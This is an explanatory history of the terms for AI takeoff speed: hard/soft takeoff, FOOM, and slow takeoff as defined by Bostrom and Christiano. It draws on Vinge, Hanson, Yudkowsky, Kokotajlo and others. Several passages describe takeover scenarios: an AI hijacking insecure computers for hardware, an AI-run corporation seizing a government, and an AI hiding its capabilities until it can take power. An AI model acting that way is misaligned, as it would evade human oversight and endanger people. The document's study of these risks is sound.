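# Hard takeoff, FOOM and slow takeoff: what the words for the speed of the AI transition mean

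## Hard and soft takeoff: the first pair of terms, 1998 to 2005

*Takeoff* means the transition from AI at about the human level to AI far beyond it. Nobody knows how quickly that would happen, or whether it would happen inside one project or across a whole economy. Since the late 1990s writers have coined several pairs of terms to describe the possibilities: hard and soft, fast and slow, continuous and discontinuous, local and distributed. These writers had different questions in mind, but later writers often treat the pairs as interchangeable, so two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" can agree on very little.

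The idea behind all the pairs of terms comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good's loop is now usually called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. Its expected product is *superintelligence*,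 AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

In the passage that Vinge quoted, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but he did not say how long the explosion would last. These are separate questions. A *timeline* is the time from now until a given level of AI arrives, while the speed of takeoff is how quickly change happens after that. Vinge addressed both in 1993. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought the runaway that followed might take "the blink of an eye". Someone else could consistently expect human-level AI in 2100 and superintelligence within a week of it, or human-level AI next year followed by three decades of gradual improvement. The economist Robin Hanson made the same distinction in *Singularity: Vinge responds*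 in September 1998, when he complained that Vinge held strong views on both the date of superhuman intelligence and the pace of change after it, but would not defend either.

### Spike and swell

By then, people on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum about nanotechnology, mind uploading and superhuman intelligence, had been arguing about speed for months. On 9 May 1998, in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Dan Clemmensen (1998) compared his own scenario, the "spike", with the "swell" of the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg. One person, or at most a few, would start the spike, which would take days or weeks and leave a single superintelligence, possibly with humans absorbed into it. A large part of the research community, or society as a whole, would start the swell, which would take perhaps a decade (still rapid by historical standards) and probably leave many superintelligences.

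Clemmensen traced all three differences to one disagreement about intelligence amplification, the use of technology to make human minds, or teams of humans and computers, more capable. In the spike, a person working with a computer finds a technique that raises their joint intelligence without first solving the hard problems of the many fields that bear on intelligence. The amplified team then finds and removes whatever is holding it back, which makes it better at finding the next obstacle. In the swell, those problems are hard to get past. A better interface between human and computer brings a modest gain, but the interface specialists cannot use that gain to make the next discovery in, say, computer networking. They publish, and a networking group applies the technique to its own problems, so each advance needs a new lab of specialists.

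Suppose, for example, that the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to two years, so every improvement arrives within two years of the start. If each improvement takes as long as the last, they arrive at a steady rate, and if each takes longer, they arrive less and less often. Good's argument shows that a clever enough machine could design a better one, but not which of these patterns the improvements would follow.

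Sandberg (1998), in a reply under the same title, accepted the summary and refined it. In his view, the spike depends on amplification raising general intelligence, which the amplified mind can then apply to new fields, while the swell assumes that amplification mostly strengthens particular skills. He allowed that one discovery could set off a cascade of others but expected cascades to run into constraints. If the obstacle is hardware and the solution is nanotechnology, learning that new field may take longer than bringing in trained nanotechnologists and giving them the amplifier. Even that might be slow if each user has to grow into a personal interface.

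Clemmensen conceded that the historical evidence was against him, since movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all amplified intelligence without producing a spike. He answered that a spike can happen only once, so its absence so far proves little. Sandberg granted that no past technique had been as powerful as the ones they were discussing. The historical record is therefore fairly weak evidence. It counts against the idea that every amplifier will set off a runaway, but neither man could use it to predict what a much stronger one would do.

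Clemmensen took the word "spike" from *The Spike*, a book on the subject by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, and used it to describe the speed of the transition. Broderick objected within a day. In *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) wrote that he had only wanted a catchy synonym for Vinge's "Singularity", the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the horizon beyond which nobody can usefully speculate. He had not meant it as a claim about speed, and he did not expect the rupture to come overnight, or even within a year. From a distance, he wrote, one could not tell whether the wall ahead was swelling or jutting straight up.

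### Vinge's three futures

In September 1998 Hanson ran a debate on Vinge's ideas. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Clemmensen and Sandberg. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians list. Vinge's replies, which Hanson had announced for 1 September in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, contain the earliest known uses of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff". Older uses may exist, since Vinge used both terms without explaining them, as if readers would understand them.

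In the replies, Vinge equated a soft takeoff with a slow transition, said it would be "ever so much safer", and hoped for one, but he thought the transition would be superfast. His 1993 essay had given a reason by analogy with evolution. In natural selection, a design is tested when the organisms that have it live or die. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations much faster still would gain a similar advantage over humans. The analogy is a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't show whether the transition would take a week or twenty years.

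The terms became a classification on 16 September, when Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, sorted the future into three cases "for planning purposes": no singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff. Many mechanisms could lie behind each. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff if the route was AI. Intelligence amplification might develop slowly and then become explosive once it worked, so slow early progress did not rule out a sudden takeoff. He associated a "gentle" takeoff with *Metaman*, Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as one global organism, and recalled that a member of a conference audience in 1982 thought this kind of takeoff had happened centuries ago.

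Vinge then ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called the exercise foolish. He put "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first. Second was no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Amplification and Metaman tied for third. By fine-grained distribution, Vinge meant intelligence arising in networks of a great many small machines. His 1993 essay had suggested that if computers were embedded everywhere and connected, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened". This differs from Clemmensen's scheme, in which a sudden transition began with a few people and ended in a single mind. Only the hardware is necessarily distributed in Vinge's scenario, so the network could still act as one agent or be controlled by one owner, but it would not have to originate in a single laboratory. In its first use as a category, then, "hard"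 described only how abrupt the transition was.

Vinge (2005) gave fuller definitions seven years later, in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people might even argue over when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes without obvious precursors. Most of what he feared followed from that lack of obvious precursors. The onset would resemble a natural disaster, such as an avalanche or an earthquake, more than a social change, and any warning signs would be too slight or too late for anyone to plan around.

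Vinge suggested it could start as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup, perhaps an inadvertent one, or as the climax of an arms race. He had worked out the arms-race case in his 1998 replies. Two states each run a military superintelligence programme, and each believes that whoever gets there first wins for good. They spy on each other with steadily better technology until the race comes down to its final hours, when both take very large risks. Vinge called this one of the few really deadly possibilities and thought it might be "a real extinction event". The danger comes from the rivalry as well as the speed, which leaves neither side time to reconsider.

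Vinge based his hope for a soft takeoff on intelligence amplification. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, and it might let people keep up as events approached the runaway. He admitted that it might not slow the transition, but somebody would still understand what was going on and have some control over it. He also reported a friend's objection, which he considered valid, that humans carry millions of years of violent evolutionary baggage and that a machine designed from scratch could be less destructive than an amplified person.

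### How the term passed to Yudkowsky

The mailing-list archive suggests that "hard takeoff" came from Vinge, although people often credit it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who became its best-known defender. Yudkowsky was among the commentators Vinge was replying to, and he used different terms that month. On 12 September Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, wrote that enhancing human intelligence had "a relatively long takeoff time" because it takes a two-stage cycle, in which technology improves minds and minds improve technology, while a pure AI would need only one stage. Five days later, in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, he contrasted a "Strong Singularity" with "the Soft". As late as October 2000, in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, he wrote of a "very-rapid-transcendence scenario". He hoped to persuade the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that it was likely,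 or at least that designers should build for it.

Yudkowsky had adopted Vinge's term by June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines a hard takeoff in its glossary as a mind's transition to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours", starting from human-equivalent intelligence or below. That December, in *how shall the singularity take off*, Spike Jones (2001) recalled Yudkowsky's remark about people "in denial of the hard-takeoff model" and called that model perhaps the best known of the singularity. The following April, a list member described the hardest takeoff he knew of, in which an AI writes all its remaining software in the last few minutes, and ascribed it to "Eliezer et al". In *Re: singularity logic loop*, Yudkowsky (2002) disowned one detail, the secret uploading of all humanity into a simulation, but did not dispute the label. In 2008 he titled a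 post "Hard Takeoff" during the debate over FOOM, his name for a rise that is both fast and local. An old version of the *AI takeoff* page on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around his writing, links first to that post and further down to an essay by Vinge.

### How hard is hard?

As the term "hard takeoff" spread, the time limit in its definition changed. The physician and researcher Gopal Sarma (2017) kept the limit short in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, while the current version of LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* page has a much longer one. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, gave no figure and defined the term by what people could do about the takeoff.

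| Source | Length of a hard takeoff | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | days or hours | may start below human level |
| Vinge, 2005 | perhaps under 100 hours | no obvious precursors |
| Barrett and Baum, 2016 | "rapidly", with no figure | no opportunity for human intervention |
| Sarma, 2017 | minutes, hours or days | starts at human level |
| LessWrong wiki | minutes, days, or months | abrupt and local |

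A transition of eight months would be hard by the LessWrong page's definition but soft by Sarma's, in which a soft takeoff lasts "many months or years". Vinge's 2005 definitions don't cover it, because they leave a gap between four days and several years. For Barrett and Baum, the classification would depend on whether anyone had the means to intervene. The LessWrong definition has also come to include a claim about where the takeoff happens, so it excludes Vinge's favourite scenario of 1998, which was very hard and finely distributed.

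Sarma also argued that a hard takeoff is a rapid change in the intelligence of AI systems, and that people wrongly picture an equally rapid upheaval in the world because the word "explosion" suggests one. Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed about this in 1998. Hanson asked for an argument that the world economy would suddenly grow very fast, and Yudkowsky answered that he was predicting the creation of a superintelligence and neither knew nor cared about economic growth.

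Sarma concluded from this, contrary to Vinge, that a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one, provided the systems' designers had given them the right values and goals that stay stable as they improve. Such systems would act with more information, insight and skill as they became more intelligent, so the sooner they became very intelligent, the more careful their actions would be. The argument has some merit, because a soft takeoff could mean years of living with systems powerful enough to upset things but not yet wise enough to do so gently.

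However, Sarma's argument holds only if the systems are well designed, and the speed of takeoff affects whether they are. Barrett and Baum point out that nobody can adjust the AI once a hard takeoff has begun, so the design has to be right beforehand. They also describe a proposal to train an AI's goals by reward and punishment while it grows, somewhat as parents raise a child, which is possible only in a soft takeoff. Let *p* be the chance that the systems turn out well designed, *d* the harm from disruption if they do, and *C* the harm if they do not. The expected harm is then *pd* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Sarma argues that a hard takeoff lowers *d*, but it also lowers *p* by removing the chance to correct mistakes. Suppose that a hard takeoff removed the disruption altogether, and that failure did a thousand times as much harm as the disruption of a successful soft takeoff. The hard takeoff would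 still be the worse choice if it reduced *p* by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A thousand is a low figure, since the possible failures include human extinction. Sarma himself says that a soft takeoff may leave people time to intervene if the first systems have design flaws, which is a reason to expect *p* to be lower in a hard takeoff.

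## FOOM and the 2008 debate: fast, and in one place

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. The debate brought the word "foom" into discussions of AI. The word imitates the sound of something going up very fast and is not an acronym.

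The earliest use of "FOOM" in the book is in Yudkowsky's comment on Hanson's post *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, dated 19 November. He wrote that nobody could have predicted the origin of life by comparing it with earlier events, and added in brackets "Life Go FOOM". Hanson used the word in the title of *AI Go Foom*, his attempt to state Yudkowsky's argument. That post is dated 10 November in the book, which must be a slip, because Hanson quotes in it something he wrote on the 18th. It went up on the 19th, so the two uses are about a day apart at most. The book leaves out most readers' comments, so someone else may have used the word first.

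Yudkowsky gave his definition on 1 December, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He expected a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and by "local" he meant in one AI system rather than across the whole economy. He thought that AI would become far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades. This would probably include molecular nanotechnology (machinery built to atomic precision), which the AI might begin by ordering custom proteins over the Internet.

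Ten days later Yudkowsky loosened the time limit, writing that his argument would still hold if the FOOM took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local FOOM, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. He was willing to extend the timescale about a hundredfold, from a week to two years, but he still held that the FOOM would be local.

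### How an AI would go FOOM

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could do AI research would be improving the system that did the research. Natural selection built the human brain, and human brains then developed science and technology, but science and technology have not changed the brain's basic design, which is the same as it was in the first farmers. By contrast, an AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could rewrite itself to use it, then look for the next improvement with a better memory.

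He compared this to interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total after time *t* is *y* = *mt*. An investor who reinvests the interest earns in proportion to the total so far, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so the total grows exponentially. Human knowledge already grows roughly exponentially with brains that stay the same, so Yudkowsky expected steeper growth once the researchers themselves were improving. He did not think anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, and he made only qualitative predictions.

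He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a chain of about 1,700 in all and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, the chain keeps growing on average, so a tiny difference in the returns decides whether anything dramatic happens.

A sudden gain in hardware could carry an AI over that threshold. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and calculates that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers all over the Internet, or rents more. Our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas an AI that succeeded in this way might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Insights could also produce jumps, as calculus did when it made many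 physics problems easier at once. The most important insight for Yudkowsky was an understanding of AI theory good enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He thought the AI could then redesign all of itself, and the real FOOM would begin.

He concluded that self-improvement would probably either peter out or go FOOM. A gradual rise would require returns to diminish at just the right rate through every insight and windfall. He also thought that people overestimate how much of the range of possible timescales their own covers. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. On a logarithmic scale that starts at one operation, the range from a week to a century is a narrow band.

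This argument is less convincing than the account of the feedback loop. The equation d*y*/d*t* = *my* has a solution for every positive *m*, so it doesn't make a doubling time of an hour more likely than one of five years. The band looks narrow only to someone with no idea how fast the AI will be. But human researchers would build the early versions at a human pace, with chips from human factories, which is some reason to expect the early stages to be slow enough to follow. Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, though he thought it unlikely and said it would count somewhat against him. He ruled out an AI that passed the smartest humans and kept improving smoothly, with no explosion.

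Yudkowsky looked to evolution for evidence that returns would hold up. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the later stages of human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. Hanson thought the factor of four was far from sufficient evidence. He said that even if Yudkowsky was right about the stretch from chimpanzee to human, the stretch above human level could be different. Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has so many visible flaws that an AI could get well past it just by correcting them. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

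### Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson had opened the debate by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools and keep the results to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed.

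Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He attributed Engelbart's failure to weak recursion, meaning that his tools did little to improve the minds making them. Hanson doubted that minds were any more open to sudden redesign than tools. In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities. He argued that a city works well by getting lots of details right, so nobody expects a theory of cities so deep that its discoverers could suddenly build one vastly better than all the rest.

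Hanson still expected fast change. He saw history as a series of growth modes, with humans, farming and industry each bringing much faster growth than the mode before. He estimated that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month. He thought the most likely cause was whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as the person would. On 22 November he described how this might happen in a post called *Emulations Go Foom*.

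In that scenario, dozens of groups start trying when a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade. When one succeeds, the news draws enormous investment to its rivals, and Hanson could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader still has to make its emulations cheaper, win over regulators and find customers, and other teams may do those things better. Growth becomes extremely fast, but it spreads through trade, copying and leaks, and the leader makes trillions without being able to take over the world.

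Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, thought that copying could also concentrate power. A government could scan a few loyal experts, run millions of copies of them at high speed and have them improve the technology in secret. Their shared aims would make them more united than any human cartel. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that human projects leak far more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees. Shulman's scenario shows that emulation would not guarantee a wide spread of power, but it depends on the copies staying loyal and the project staying secret. Fast growth alone would not ensure either.

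Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about speed, but by less than it seems. In December Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's claim as a gain of over twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, in about a week. Yudkowsky said this was wrong. He expected some years of work to reach the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude on the way to nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson was measuring capability by something like economic product. At the growth rate he himself forecast, an economy would take between fourteen months and five years to double sixty times. Both men expected change faster than any in history. Their main disagreement was over whether one project could keep the gains to itself. Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

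### What keeps the gains in one place

Yudkowsky's case for locality rested on how hard it is for AIs to share what they have learned. Two AIs of different design that look at the same apple form their own internal concepts of it, and neither can simply load the other's. In 2008, AI developers could get data, but rarely knowledge that another program had already learned. An improvement to one AI's code would be equally hard to sell to an AI with different code. Yudkowsky argued that AIs able to understand and adapt each other's improvements would already be able to do AI theory, and that the takeoff should have started somewhere by then.

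*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) set out the two extremes more evenly, with an analogy for each. One was China, which was growing faster than Australia because it could easily import knowledge that others had produced. The other was chimpanzees, which never caught up with our ancestors because the genes for better brains did not cross between the species.

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
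|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | few, and secretive | very many, selling their innovations |
| AI designs | too different to share improvements | similar enough to trade code and knowledge |
| Main source of an AI's progress | its own changes to itself | the rest of the AI economy |
| An AI that grows very large | stays a single agent | splits into parts with their own goals |
| Those who fall behind | the leader can shut them down | they catch up on cheap knowledge |
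| Result | one AI in control | much trade, no global coordination |

Yudkowsky still leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected very large returns on self-improvement. But he partly accepted Hanson's argument that successful methods would spread and make AIs more alike. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared algorithms, and Yudkowsky wrote that the global scenario was no longer "completely unthinkable" to him. He added that the two outcomes might be balanced closely enough for policy to decide between them. Because brains cannot install new algorithms, even a global takeoff might leave humans out of the growth, like a poor country that nobody can invest in.

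### From speed to a single winner

People often infer from a fast takeoff that the outcome will be unipolar, with one actor or one AI in control, but this depends on the size of the leader's lead as well as on speed. If capability doubles every *T* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the runner-up. A six-month lead makes it about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. This comparison assumes that the lead stays at six months. If rivals can copy everything immediately, *L* is zero and the leader has no advantage at any speed. Vinge's hard but finely distributed takeoff could be an example.

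Extreme speed is almost enough to produce a single winner. Yudkowsky imagined an AI finding a trick that gives it superintelligence and nanotechnology five seconds later. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds, so the first AI wins, although Yudkowsky did not think returns that extreme were plausible. He also described a case in which a large jump in capability towards the end makes a seven-day lead decisive. That still requires that no one copies the method during those seven days.

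A leader can also be far ahead of the runner-up but less capable than all its rivals combined. If it is 64 times as capable as each of a thousand rivals, it has only about a sixteenth of their combined capability. Whether that matters depends on how well many minds work together. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, with some five thousand voting on a typical move. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that crowds of humans combine their abilities badly, though he later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence.

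The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a takeoff spread over years and many projects could give one of them a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. He suggested that since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of thirty years has been enough. If a soft takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, the lead needed should shrink in proportion, to between three years and about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and a company that hoarded its discoveries might keep one for the few years that counted.

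He later withdrew the last step. In Kokotajlo (2021), *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in distance as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both cars, as it would if 90% of a company's new ideas came from public research, the gap in distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks a great deal. If a lead in time shrinks in proportion as growth speeds up, faster growth doesn't increase the leader's relative advantage in capability. By the time capability doubled every month, the six-month lead would have shrunk to about a week, and the leader would still be only about 1.2 times as capable as its rival.

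Kokotajlo told a commenter that the correction led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", at least where takeoff is distributed. He did not rule out the possibility, though, and thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the research that mattered would probably be enough. A reader suggested that spying and leaks depend on people and may not speed up along with the technology, so secrets would last longer relative to the pace of progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor but was not sure it would be strong enough. When another reader asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, which would rescue part of the original argument, he answered "maybe".

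The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom people often cited for the view Kokotajlo was attacking, agreed that a major power might pull ahead and easily win a war, but did not expect this of smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation, perhaps already controlled by its own AIs, taking over the US government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. Such a corporation would need an advantage over the people it had to persuade or outmanoeuvre, which could be much smaller than an advantage over the world.

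### How the word came loose

"Foom" began to lose its sense of happening in one place almost as soon as Yudkowsky had defined it. Hanson had already applied the word to a whole economy of emulations. Yudkowsky complained on 1 December of people who said that humanity was already going through a FOOM, yet two days later he described Hanson's view of AI as a "collective FOOM". By 2013 he needed an adjective to make the scope clear, and the outline in *New report*, the post announcing his paper, distinguishes a "local" FOOM in one project from a "global" one across the economy. The foreword to the collected debate explains "foom" as AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly, and doesn't mention place. In that sense it means little more than "hard takeoff", which Yudkowsky had himself treated as equivalent in 2008.

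Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff also depended less on recursive self-improvement than the word FOOM suggests. His post *Hard Takeoff* called recursive self-improvement the most important reason to expect a break with the past, but not the only one. The arrival of human intelligence had been such a break, even though no human had rewritten a brain.

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes returned to something close to the original meaning. His *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, through recursive self-improvement and with very little computing power. He wrote that such scenarios had been common a decade or two earlier, but that most safety researchers now considered them extremely unlikely or already refuted. Byrnes was much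 closer to believing in them. He expected a different and far more powerful kind of AI than the present one. He conceded that people rarely overlook a very profitable technology for years, but argued that it does happen, giving wheels on suitcases as one example.

The small amount of computing power makes it easier for an unknown team to get there first, since the team doesn't need a large budget or a data centre that others would notice. It would also make the team easier to copy, because anyone who learned the method could run it. A basement project's chances of being the only winner would therefore depend on keeping its method secret as well as on the speed of its AI.

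## Slow takeoff: Bostrom's clock and Christiano's growth test

"Slow takeoff" has two well-known definitions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom timed the step from human-level AI to superintelligence and called it slow if it took decades or centuries. In 2018 Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The result of Christiano's test depends mostly on what weaker AI has done before AI reaches human level, a period that Bostrom's definition doesn't cover.

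### Bostrom's three speeds

Bostrom's moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and his fast one lasts minutes to days. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an overview of the competing terms, he thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let people test gradually more powerful systems. In a fast takeoff hardly anyone could react, so the outcome would depend heavily on events inside the leading project, as in Yudkowsky's FOOM. Vinge's soft takeoff, which he described in 2005 as lasting years, would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

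*Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's model as one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached the human level, because success would attract money. Effort would rise faster after "crossover", the point at which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. If effort is then proportional to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, and linearly when recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom thought recalcitrance was more likely to fall, partly because a project could buy much more hardware and its AI could quickly read what humans had written. He concluded that a fast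 or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

Crossover may be a long way off even for a company that uses its own products. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. That saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. A participant in the reading group also doubted that there would still be cheap hardware and unread text to exploit when AI reached the human level, since developers would have used them on the way. The development of language models supports this objection, because developers trained them on much of the public web from early on.

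The start and end points of Bostrom's clock are also vague. An AI could be far better than any human at mathematics and still worse than most people at running a shop, so two people could disagree by years about when the clock starts. They could also disagree about when it stops, depending on whether they think superintelligence has to outdo the best individuals or the whole of civilisation.

### Christiano's growth test

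In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano (2018) gave two reasons for expecting a slow takeoff in his sense. A worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. If both are true, the worse version comes first and transforms the world before the better one exists. He thought that people who expected a fast takeoff were picturing very powerful AI arriving in a world much like that of 2018.

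An economy that doubles every *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year:

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output currently doubles about every 25 years, so a slow takeoff requires four years of growth at about six times the current rate before growth reaches 100% a year. The four-year period must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it doubles.

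Two invented paths show how the test works. Output starts at 1 in both:

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path B: growth | Path B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.32 | 3% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.65 | 3% | 1.09 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.15 | 3% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 60% | 3.43 | 3% | 1.16 |
| 6 | 110% | 7.21 | 3% | 1.19 |
| 15 | | | 3% | 1.56 |
| 16 | | | 100% | 3.12 |

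Path A is slow, because output more than doubles in the first four years and does not double within one year until year 6. Path B is fast, because output grows by only about 13% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. Yet by the end of year 6 the world on Path A is six times as rich as the world on Path B, and it reaches its first one-year doubling a decade earlier. Christiano meant this when he wrote that a slow takeoff gives AI a larger impact, sooner.

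Bostrom could not classify path A from these figures. He would call it moderate if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took one year and fast if it took two days, while Christiano would call it slow in both cases.

Yudkowsky thought "sooner" was disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI to have its large impact later, measured from the present. That impact comes sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. The two paths support his point because their dates are arbitrary. If path B's doubling came in year 3, its takeoff would still be fast but would come before path A's.

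The historical record gives Christiano some support. The research group AI Impacts generalised his test in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), asking whether world output had ever doubled in *n* years without having doubled earlier in 4*n* years or less. It found only two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled earlier in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without having doubled earlier in 24,000 years or less, though the estimates for that period are sparse.

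By this test the Industrial Revolution was slow, but the beginning of farming, which coincides with the older exception, was fast. Hanson counted both among the few great changes in the rate of growth, and they may be the best precedents for AI.

### Would there be a boom first?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's case passage by passage in an online chat, and the two then argued about it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky rejected the picture of a fast takeoff as a leap in growth from 3% to 3,000% a year. He expected growth to stay at about 5% until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He was willing to call this fast by Christiano's test, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a doubling of output. But he thought the wording misrepresented his view, because humans would never see the rapid growth.

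His main objection was that an AI with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and chimpanzees have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano considered chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few changes could make their descendants far better at both. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find such improvements earlier and in smaller steps. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either. He argued that a modest change to a chimpanzee's brain had produced a mind general enough to build them, which suggests that AI researchers could come across a similar change.

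Christiano's answer explains why the gap between chimpanzees and humans may be a poor guide to AI, but it doesn't show that useful abilities will arrive gradually. He based that claim on the record of other technologies, and he regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Yudkowsky also thought that useful AI might exist for years without raising output much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when trials and approvals cause most of the delay, and a self-driving car earns nothing until regulators allow it on the road. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander added, on Yudkowsky's side, that an AI planning to seize power might pretend to be less capable than it was, which would keep its abilities out of the growth figures until it no longer needed to hide them.

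The point about regulation has some force, because doubling output in four years is a demanding condition. Suppose AI could raise production in only a third of the economy, while regulation and habit kept the rest from growing. That third would have to quadruple in four years for total output to double. Christiano's answer on delay was that a weaker AI should also take an intermediate time to deploy, so some of its effects would still arrive before those of a stronger one.

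### What output can miss

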